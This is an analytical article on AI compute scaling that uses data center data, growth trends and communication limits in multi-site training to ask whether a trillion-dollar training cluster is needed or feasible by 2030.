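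Estimating the hardware that the forecast requires shows how far its cost is from a trillion dollars. Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, using chips that average 30% of their peak speed.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must average 1.16 × 10²² FLOP per second.
2. At 30% of peak, the cluster needs a peak speed of 3.86 × 10²² FLOP per second.
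3. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster needs about 19.5 million H100-equivalents.

The power and cost then depend on when the developer buys. The first two rows of the table below use the computing per gigawatt of Colossus 2 and Hyperion, with Bernstein's prices. The third row assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving by 35% a year and a gigawatt still costs about $40 billion.

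| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Facility power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the largest sites of 2026 | 19.5 million | 19 GW | $700 billion |
| Due in early 2028 | 19.5 million | 10 GW | $400 billion |
| Middle of 2030, if gains continue | 19.5 million | 5 GW | $190 billion |

The last figure is close to Epoch AI's $200 billion and to the price of the system that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030, although that system would draw more power.

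The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a run entirely in 16-bit would need twice the chips, power and money. Doubling the run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would double all three again, to about 78 million H100-equivalents and $750 billion at 2030 prices. Stretching the run from 100 days to 200 would halve them. The cost approaches a trillion dollars only if the run is both well above the trend and entirely in 16-bit.

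A trillion dollars might buy 104 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2030. Running them for 100 days at 30% of peak would take about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, five times the figure on Epoch AI's trend. Whether a developer could make good use of a run that large is a separate question. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of leading clusters has grown about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a $200 billion cluster in 2030 would be followed by a trillion-dollar one in 2032 or 2033.

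### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, expects growth in the largest training systems to slow within a few years. His *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares GPT-4's system in 2022, at 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, with the one OpenAI was due to have at Abilene, Texas, in 2026, at about 1.1 × 10²¹. That is a 160-fold increase in four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. Better chips account for about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the rest comes from higher spending.

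Spending on the largest system was rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably out of reach unless AI had passed some major capability threshold by then. Once spending stops rising, training systems would grow only as fast as chips improve, at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold would take another 22 years at the slower rate, until about 2050.

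A reader replied that Nesov's later growth rate was too low. Chip factories would keep expanding even without a spending boom, the reader argued, perhaps by 1.3-fold a year, and chips might improve by 1.2-fold a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22, which is still a severe slowdown.

Construction times could slow growth even if funding is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A few thousand chips can be rented almost at once, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see what one stage earns before paying for the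 next have to wait longer each time.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing capacity in 2025, and that capacity was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times push the date back to about 2035. These figures cover all of the company's computing capacity, so a single trillion-dollar training cluster would come later still. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, since a developer can give them a larger share of its chips.

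*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress, as measured by METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, converted to FLOP, also grew at a steady rate.

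Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The efficiency of algorithms, in turn, improves at a rate that depends on how much computing researchers have for experiments, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Over time this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute).

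Here γ measures how much a longer run helps when algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.8-fold. The number r measures how well extra experiments turn into better algorithms. They cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, so doubling experiment compute eventually makes algorithms almost twice as efficient.

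If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's computing, the formula makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to the growth rate of computing, so halving the growth rate of computing would halve the horizon's growth rate.

To check whether γ stays constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from computing. A single value of γ accounted for about 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The Llama models all trained on the same text regardless of size, so some used their computing less efficiently than others. When the researchers counted only the minimum computing needed to reach each model's training loss (its error in predicting text), the figure rose to 95%. This is decent support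 for a constant γ, but it comes from only two families, and the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In that projection, computing keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

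The delay is longer for more distant milestones because each remaining doubling of the horizon takes longer. If computing growth halves, so that each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven, a milestone two doublings away slips by 14 months and one six doublings away slips by three and a half years.

The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that γ falls as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. In a separate variation, they counted human researchers as well as experiments, and halving the growth of computing then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

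Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. A horizon of one working month, about 166 hours, is 2.6 doublings further. At the recent pace, AI would reach it around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the four-year delay would not apply to that milestone.

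The simple rule also does not easily explain the faster pace, because under it horizons can grow twice as fast only if computing does too. A more likely explanation is that AI now does part of the research, as METR's 80% guess suggests, and the simple version of the model leaves out research labor. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already described substantial automation of AI research as likely once horizons reached tens of hours. It also predicted that limits on computing would slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

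Short forecasts therefore need the trillion-dollar cluster least, because most of the chips are already in hand and algorithms keep improving for a time after chip deliveries slow. One reader of Nesov's post guessed in the comments that if companies froze their computing and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half. The reader also expected that a slowdown in computing by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

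The longer a forecast runs, the more of its progress falls in the period when growth may be slow. In August, Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. In the later outcomes, today's methods and chips prove inadequate, and developers need many more years of larger training runs. AGI most needs a trillion-dollar cluster in these outcomes, but AI has also earned less than investors hoped, so developers would struggle to raise the money and might find nobody willing to pay.

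### Better algorithms need chips too

The argument that AI can advance without the giant cluster depends on software improving quickly. Skeptics reply that researchers improve software by running experiments on the same scarce chips, so if growth in computing slows, progress in algorithms will slow too.

The forecasters mostly accept this. In Dean's forecast, research experiments take 4% of the leading company's computing in 2024 and 35% by the end of 2027. The company uses only about 6% of its chips to run AI researchers, because additional researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the method behind AI 2027, is more cautious about computing. Treating experiment compute as a separate input pushed the median date for superhuman coding back by about a year, and slower projected growth in the leader's computing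 and staff added roughly another year.

This is a good argument that forecasts depend on the size of the fleet, but a much weaker one that they depend on one huge cluster. Experiments are mostly separate jobs that can run at different sites, and final training runs are a small part of research computing, as Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI show. A developer with 25 gigawatts spread over dozens of unconnected sites could run most of the experiments that a single 25-gigawatt cluster could, but it couldn't use all those chips on one model.

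The harder disagreement is about how far AI labor can replace computing. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that it can't, which rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, where AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Their variant that includes researchers is less restrictive, giving labor about two-thirds of the weight in finding new algorithms and experiments about one-third.

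Under that version, if AI multiplied the effective research workforce tenfold every year, algorithms would in the long run become about 4.3 times more efficient each year, even with no growth in experiment compute. That is faster than the 3.5-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate for recent progress. But the formula assumes that extra researchers can always at least partly make up for missing experiments. If a million AI researchers run out of useful things to do without more chips, the gain largely disappears.

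The AI Futures Model leaves this question open. With Lifland's parameters, most progress toward AGI comes from software in most simulations. In 38% of simulations, once AI has taken over the research, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so continued acceleration also depends on growth in computing power. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of full automation. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available. These slower simulations are closest to Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a smaller cluster produces AGI and the trillion-dollar cluster is for what follows.

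### Would the capability pay for the cluster?

It is more plausible that AI able to do most white-collar work would lead to the cluster being built than that such AI requires the cluster, because there could be enough money to pay for it. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. In a simplified economic model that Epoch cites, if one large enough training run could automate all work, the best policy would be to put more than a tenth of the world's output into AI.

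Epoch AI doubts that investors would act this way, because nobody knows the returns in advance and a thousandfold increase in computing would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief in 2024 when Sam Altman tried to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips and data centers. Strong revenue would reduce that doubt.

If AI matched the best human researchers in late 2027 and companies ordered new chip factories at once, the factories would open around 2032, based on Epoch AI's estimate that they take four to five years to build. AI might shorten construction, but a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 would have to rely largely on factories and power plants already planned before the breakthrough.

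Companies and governments might also choose not to build the cluster. Lifland and colleagues assume in their November forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their best researchers. If governments took that advice, the arrival of such AI could delay the cluster for years.

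## How does the build-out compare with the forecast so far?

Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026 has come true, at least for the size of sites. He expected the year's largest training cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt and hold 1 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026 the largest AI data center had 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and another site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. His projection of 10 gigawatts for 2028 looks out of reach for any single site, because the largest now under construction will have about 2.3 gigawatts when Microsoft finishes it that year.

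The site figures in this table come from Epoch AI's data. They count IT power, while Aschenbrenner's figures are for facility power.

| Year | Projected power | Largest site by IT power | Projected H100-equivalents | Largest site by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 MW | 237 MW (Google, Papillion) | 100,000 | 100,000 (Colossus 1) |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) | 1 million | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
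| 2028 | 10 GW | 2,263 MW (Fairwater Wisconsin, under construction) | 10 million | 3.7 million (Hyperion, due in January 2028) |

### The largest sites of 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, first. Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion, which also fits Aschenbrenner's "tens of billions".

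He got the power right partly because two errors canceled out. The largest site of 2024 had 237 megawatts, more than twice what he assumed, but the power of the largest site then grew 4.4-fold in 26 months, not tenfold as he expected. Computing capacity grew about as fast as he expected, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1.1 million in July 2026.

The difference comes from his rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Papillion's IT equipment needed about 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2's needs 0.86 kilowatts, or about 1.2 with cooling and losses, so the rule is nearly right for 2026.

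A large site may also not be used as a single training cluster. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many jobs at once, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Among models released by August 2025, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the most power in training, on a cluster of about 150 megawatts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI. EPRI expected the power of the largest run to grow about 2.6-fold a year from roughly 100 megawatts in early 2025. At that rate, the largest run would use about 550 megawatts in late 2026, half of what Aschenbrenner projected for a single cluster.

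### How Epoch AI sizes a data center

Companies rarely publish the size of their sites, so most of these numbers are estimates. Epoch AI starts from news reports, permits and satellite images. It distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses by looking for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment gives away the size, because almost all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates

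IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, which gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists 144,480 gallons of water a minute, equivalent to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

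When Epoch AI knows a site's chip count, it multiplies that by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom disclose the chip count. For Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources that gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and settled on 147.

The cooling method can go badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. After several rounds of correction, it expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. New Carlisle could therefore have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so its lead over Colossus 2 means little. Estimates of computing capacity are even less certain, because Epoch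 AI often has to guess which chips a site uses from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites under 100 megawatts, which are hard to find. The gap matters less for tracking the largest sites, which are the hardest to hide, but a record-holder outside the United States could still be missing. There is little sign of one in China so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

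### What companies are building for 2028

Epoch AI counts a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. Under that rule, these are the largest sites by final size:

| Site | Main users | Final IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
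| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Including cooling and power losses, Fairwater Wisconsin will need about 2.7 gigawatts, a little over a quarter of what Aschenbrenner projected for 2028. If it gets as much computing per gigawatt as Hyperion, it will have about 5 million H100-equivalents, half of the 10 million he projected.

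The five sites total 9.1 gigawatts of IT power, or about 11 gigawatts of facility power. The industry is therefore building about as much capacity as his 2028 cluster, but it is split among sites owned by five different companies. OpenAI is a main user of two of the sites and Anthropic of another two, so even a developer that could train one model across all its sites would have less than half of the total capacity.

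### Two growth trends, and where they lead

The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since August 2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7). Epoch AI estimated this rate by fitting an exponential curve to six successive records, from 237 megawatts at Papillion to 946 at Colossus 2. New Carlisle set a seventh record in October 2026, toward the low end of the range the curve implies.

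The end of 2030 is fifty months after that record, enough time for five doublings. If the trend continues, the largest site would then have about 33 gigawatts of IT power, or 40 gigawatts with cooling and losses. Bernstein's prices imply a cost of $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power for Nvidia's Rubin systems. At that cost, a site passes a trillion dollars at about 22 gigawatts, which the trend reaches around June 2030, in line with Aschenbrenner's schedule.

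Epoch AI found that the three record sites due in 2028 have about half the power that this line gives for their dates. It also fitted a curve with a break in it to all eleven points, past and future. After the break, the record grows only 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 20 months. At that rate, the largest site would have about 6 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2030 and would cost roughly $250 billion.

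Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. The original trend is fitted to only six points, and two of them mark New Carlisle passing its own previous record. Any of the points could be off by several months or a few hundred megawatts. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and sizes 10,000 times within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and at the slower rates all of the planned sites fit the original trend. The data also leave out sites where construction has not started, which limits them to the next two or three years.

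That last explanation is more plausible for 2030 than for early 2028. Staying on the ten-month trend would require a site with almost 4 gigawatts of IT power by May 2028. A project that large would probably be visible in satellite images by now, and Epoch AI believes it has found most of the sites that will set records through 2028. So the 2028 slowdown is probably real, though it could be temporary.

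Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to a June analysis by Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year, almost the same as the 3.2-fold in Aschenbrenner's table. Nearly all of the growth Epoch AI found comes from site power, which grew 2.3-fold a year, and computing per watt, which grew about 1.4-fold a year. If the trend continued from Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the largest site would reach Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million around April 2030.

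Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, again short of the trend from Colossus 2, which gives about 6.5 million. If site power grows 1.5-fold a year and chips keep improving at the recent pace, the largest site would have about 30 million at the end of 2030, just under a third of what Aschenbrenner projected.

### The forecasts from 2025

Two groups made more modest projections a year after *Situational Awareness*, and the sites have kept up with both. Pilz and colleagues projected 9 gigawatts for June 2030 by assuming that the leading system's power would keep doubling every year. That rate implies about 0.7 gigawatts in October 2026 and 2.2 in May 2028. New Carlisle, at about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, and Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.7, are both ahead of that trend. Pilz and colleagues thought a 2-gigawatt system in 2028 was likely feasible, but expected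 a 9-gigawatt system by 2030 to face severe problems with permits, equipment and possibly local opposition.

EPRI forecast the power of the largest training run, which may occupy part of a site or several sites. Its method treats power as the result of three other trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in the length of runs).

EPRI assumed that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and training runs get 10% to 20% longer. If efficiency improves by 33% and runs get 20% longer, the power needed for the largest run grows 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.2), or 2.6-fold, a year. EPRI also sampled at random from ranges for all three and got growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from which it projected that the largest run would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

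The forecast depends heavily on its assumption about the length of training runs. Leading developers had been lengthening their runs by about 50% a year, which let them use more computing without a matching increase in power. Many runs now last about 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later on better chips. Developers can't stretch their runs much longer, so EPRI expects them to add power faster than before. They might instead settle for slower growth in computing, in which case the forecast is too high. EPRI considers the upper end of the range less achievable and did not model the supply of electricity in detail.

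It also estimated that AI data centers in the United States had about 5 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and could exceed 50 gigawatts by 2030. Aschenbrenner's cluster would need about twice the 2030 figure to train a single model.

| Projection for 2030 | What it measures | Power, with cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | One training cluster | 100 GW |
| Ten-month doubling continues | One site, end of year | about 40 GW |
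| EPRI, 2025 | One training run | 4 to 16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | One site, June | 9 GW |
| Site power grows 1.5-fold a year | One site, end of year | about 7 GW |

Even growth of 2.7-fold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, gives a site of about 78 gigawatts, including cooling and losses. No estimate based on measured growth reaches 100 gigawatts.

### Fleets are growing faster than sites

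OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This is a competitor's estimate, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

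These numbers are much closer to the forecasts than the sites are. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean projected that the leading company would have 10 gigawatts of power and 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. OpenAI's plan would match that power. To match the computing, OpenAI would have to grow from 1.7 million to 15 million H100-equivalents in two years, or about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025.

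Developers' fleets are spread over many sites, though, and increasingly so. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was three times the size of the world's largest site. It may be five times as large by the end of 2026, and about eight times as large at the end of 2027 if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts by then. Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle at the end of 2025 and more at other Amazon and Google sites. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Developers are getting the computing that forecasters expected, but through many medium-sized leases.

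The companies that own the most chips don't give all of them to their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would hold five times as many as the world had bought. Epoch AI expects the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026, to about 60 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80% of the world's computing within five years. After that, neither company could expand its computing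 faster than the supply of chips grows.

### Build times and delays

Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a wider range, also from Epoch AI, of just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing.

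Colossus 2 is one of the quickest build-outs. It went from no working chips in February 2025 to 239 megawatts in October and 946 megawatts in June 2026, about 16 months. Hyperion is much slower. Epoch AI's records for the site begin in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first chips there to start working in January 2028.

Some large sites have kept closer to schedule than others. In August 2025 EPRI reported that OpenAI planned to have 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene by 2026. The site had 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, which is equivalent to 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts of facility power, so OpenAI got nearly all of the planned power on time. New Carlisle slipped a little. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site's next expansion that month, but by September it expected it in October. The most serious delay is at Fairwater Wisconsin, where Microsoft paused the second phase in January 2025.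 Epoch AI took this to mean that the project would take longer than planned. The site is due to become the world's largest in 2028, so another delay there would make that year's largest site smaller than expected.

Short build times also mean that nobody can yet identify the sites that will lead in 2030. If the largest sites continue to take two years, a company could break ground as late as the end of 2028 and finish by the end of 2030. But a site several times the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would probably take much longer, and the only detailed plan for a site that large has a six-year schedule.

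### The 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 gigawatts of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The "10 gigawatts" in many headlines refers to the new energy infrastructure, as Deutscher (2026) explained in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Only 800 megawatts of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction runs through 2032.

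Nvidia is backing an initial phase of about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power and has an option to support another 3.8, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. OpenAI needs the second phase to reach 8 gigawatts, but Nvidia has not yet promised to support it.

Most of the project was still only planned in late November. The developers want to build up to 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, but Ohio regulators were still considering the first plant, of 1.7 gigawatts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that the company had halved the project area in its permit application.

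On November 18 the county commissioners approved a term sheet, a nonbinding summary of the deal's main points (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The term sheet (Pike County, 2026) describes up to 17 data center buildings, with construction expected to begin in 2026, and the county is inviting public comment before a final agreement. The developer owes the county smaller annual payments if fewer buildings go up, so the deal allows for a campus that never reaches full size.

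Eight gigawatts across 17 buildings is about 470 megawatts each, so the 2028 phase amounts to roughly two buildings. If capacity then grew evenly until 2032, the campus would have about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power in 2030. At Bernstein's prices, that much capacity would cost about $200 billion, and the finished campus would cost about $360 billion.

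## Can one training run use that much computing power?

Engineers could probably train one model on a trillion dollars' worth of chips by 2030, even with the chips spread over dozens of sites. Developers are less likely to want to, because most of their computing goes to experiments and serving customers. If a company divided its computing as OpenAI recently has, it would need a fleet worth almost $6 trillion to devote a trillion dollars of chips to a single run.

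### How chips share one run

Developers combine several ways of dividing a run among chips. These methods differ mainly in how often the chips have to communicate, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups pool their gradients over the network only once, at the end of each gradient step. A gradient is a list of suggested changes, with one number for each parameter.

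Other methods, called model parallelism, divide the model itself among chips. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers (stages of the model's calculation) and passes its output to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside a layer, so the chips exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them on any piece of text. Developers can put different experts on different chips, but then the chips must communicate in every layer.

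Splitting training further by any one method adds communication overhead, so it is most efficient to combine several methods in moderation. The developers of Falcon-180B split its training 64 ways by data, 8 ways by pipeline and 8 ways by tensor, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

Tensor parallelism needs such fast links that developers keep it within a rack or a small group of servers. Data parallelism is least affected by distance, because its chips can work for seconds before they need to exchange data.

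### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the most detailed public design for a very large multi-site training run. The design places data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. Each site holds a copy of the model, and the sites pool their gradients at every training step.

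1. Ten gigawatts of facility power supports about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of peak speed, they perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the largest run of the time, Grok 4's.
2. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active at a time, on 2,000 trillion tokens of data.
3. Each gradient step uses a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
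4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). A link of 6 petabits per second carries them in about 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24.

Pooling gradients therefore takes less than 5% as long as the computation. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, pooling would add at most five days to the run.

A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but would add less than 0.2% to the total cost. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

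The weakest assumption is the batch size. A larger batch gives a better estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond a point, called the critical batch size, extra text adds little. Epoch AI got its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from a 2025 finding by Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches couldn't grow beyond that, the 10-gigawatt run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and pooling gradients would take about four-fifths as long as the computation.

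Epoch AI's design uses 2025 hardware and has about 9 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eleventh of what a trillion dollars could buy in 2030. The same formulas give the requirements for 104 million H100-equivalents, which would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

| | Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design | A trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
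| Parameters | 72 trillion | 230 trillion |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens | 6,300 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Link speed needed to keep pooling under 5% | 6 petabits per second | 33 petabits per second |

The larger network would cost roughly $2 billion, or 0.2% of a trillion dollars, if the cluster occupied about 58 sites of the same average size. The servers would also need enough bandwidth to use the links. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design can send and receive about 44 petabits per second in all, too little for two links of 33 petabits per second each. The developer could fit more network ports, use larger sites, or let pooling take 10% as long as the computation, which would lower the requirement to 15 petabits per second.

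A single campus would still be simpler than several linked sites. Long-distance links can fail, and software that coordinates dozens of sites is harder to write. A developer would also need separate building permits at every site and permission to lay fiber across state lines. A single campus can run any training method that works across scattered sites, and future methods that need constant communication might work only there. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest sites they can power and to link several only when they have to, probably for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

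### How delay limits the size of a model

Every exchange between chips takes some minimum time, however much bandwidth the developer adds. In 2024 Epoch AI worked out the largest model that a developer could train before those delays used up the whole run.

A common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N tokens, and with batches of B tokens that takes 20N ÷ B steps. Each step goes through every layer twice, once to make predictions and once to work out the gradients. With two matrix multiplications per layer and an exchange after each one, the chips have to exchange data four times per layer in every step. This gives

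N ≤ (length of run × B) ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay per exchange).

With a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, 40 times as much as the trillion-dollar run.

Long before that, a run would stop using its chips efficiently. By the same analysis, this happens above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a run limited to three months, because moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic. The trillion-dollar run is 25 times that size. But the threshold assumes that batches grow only with the cube root of the model's size. When Epoch AI used a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues, in which batches grow almost with the square root of the data, the threshold rose to around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six times the trillion-dollar run. So whether one huge run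 is feasible, on one campus or across many sites, depends mostly on whether batches can keep growing. Two sets of experiments at much smaller scales suggest that they can.

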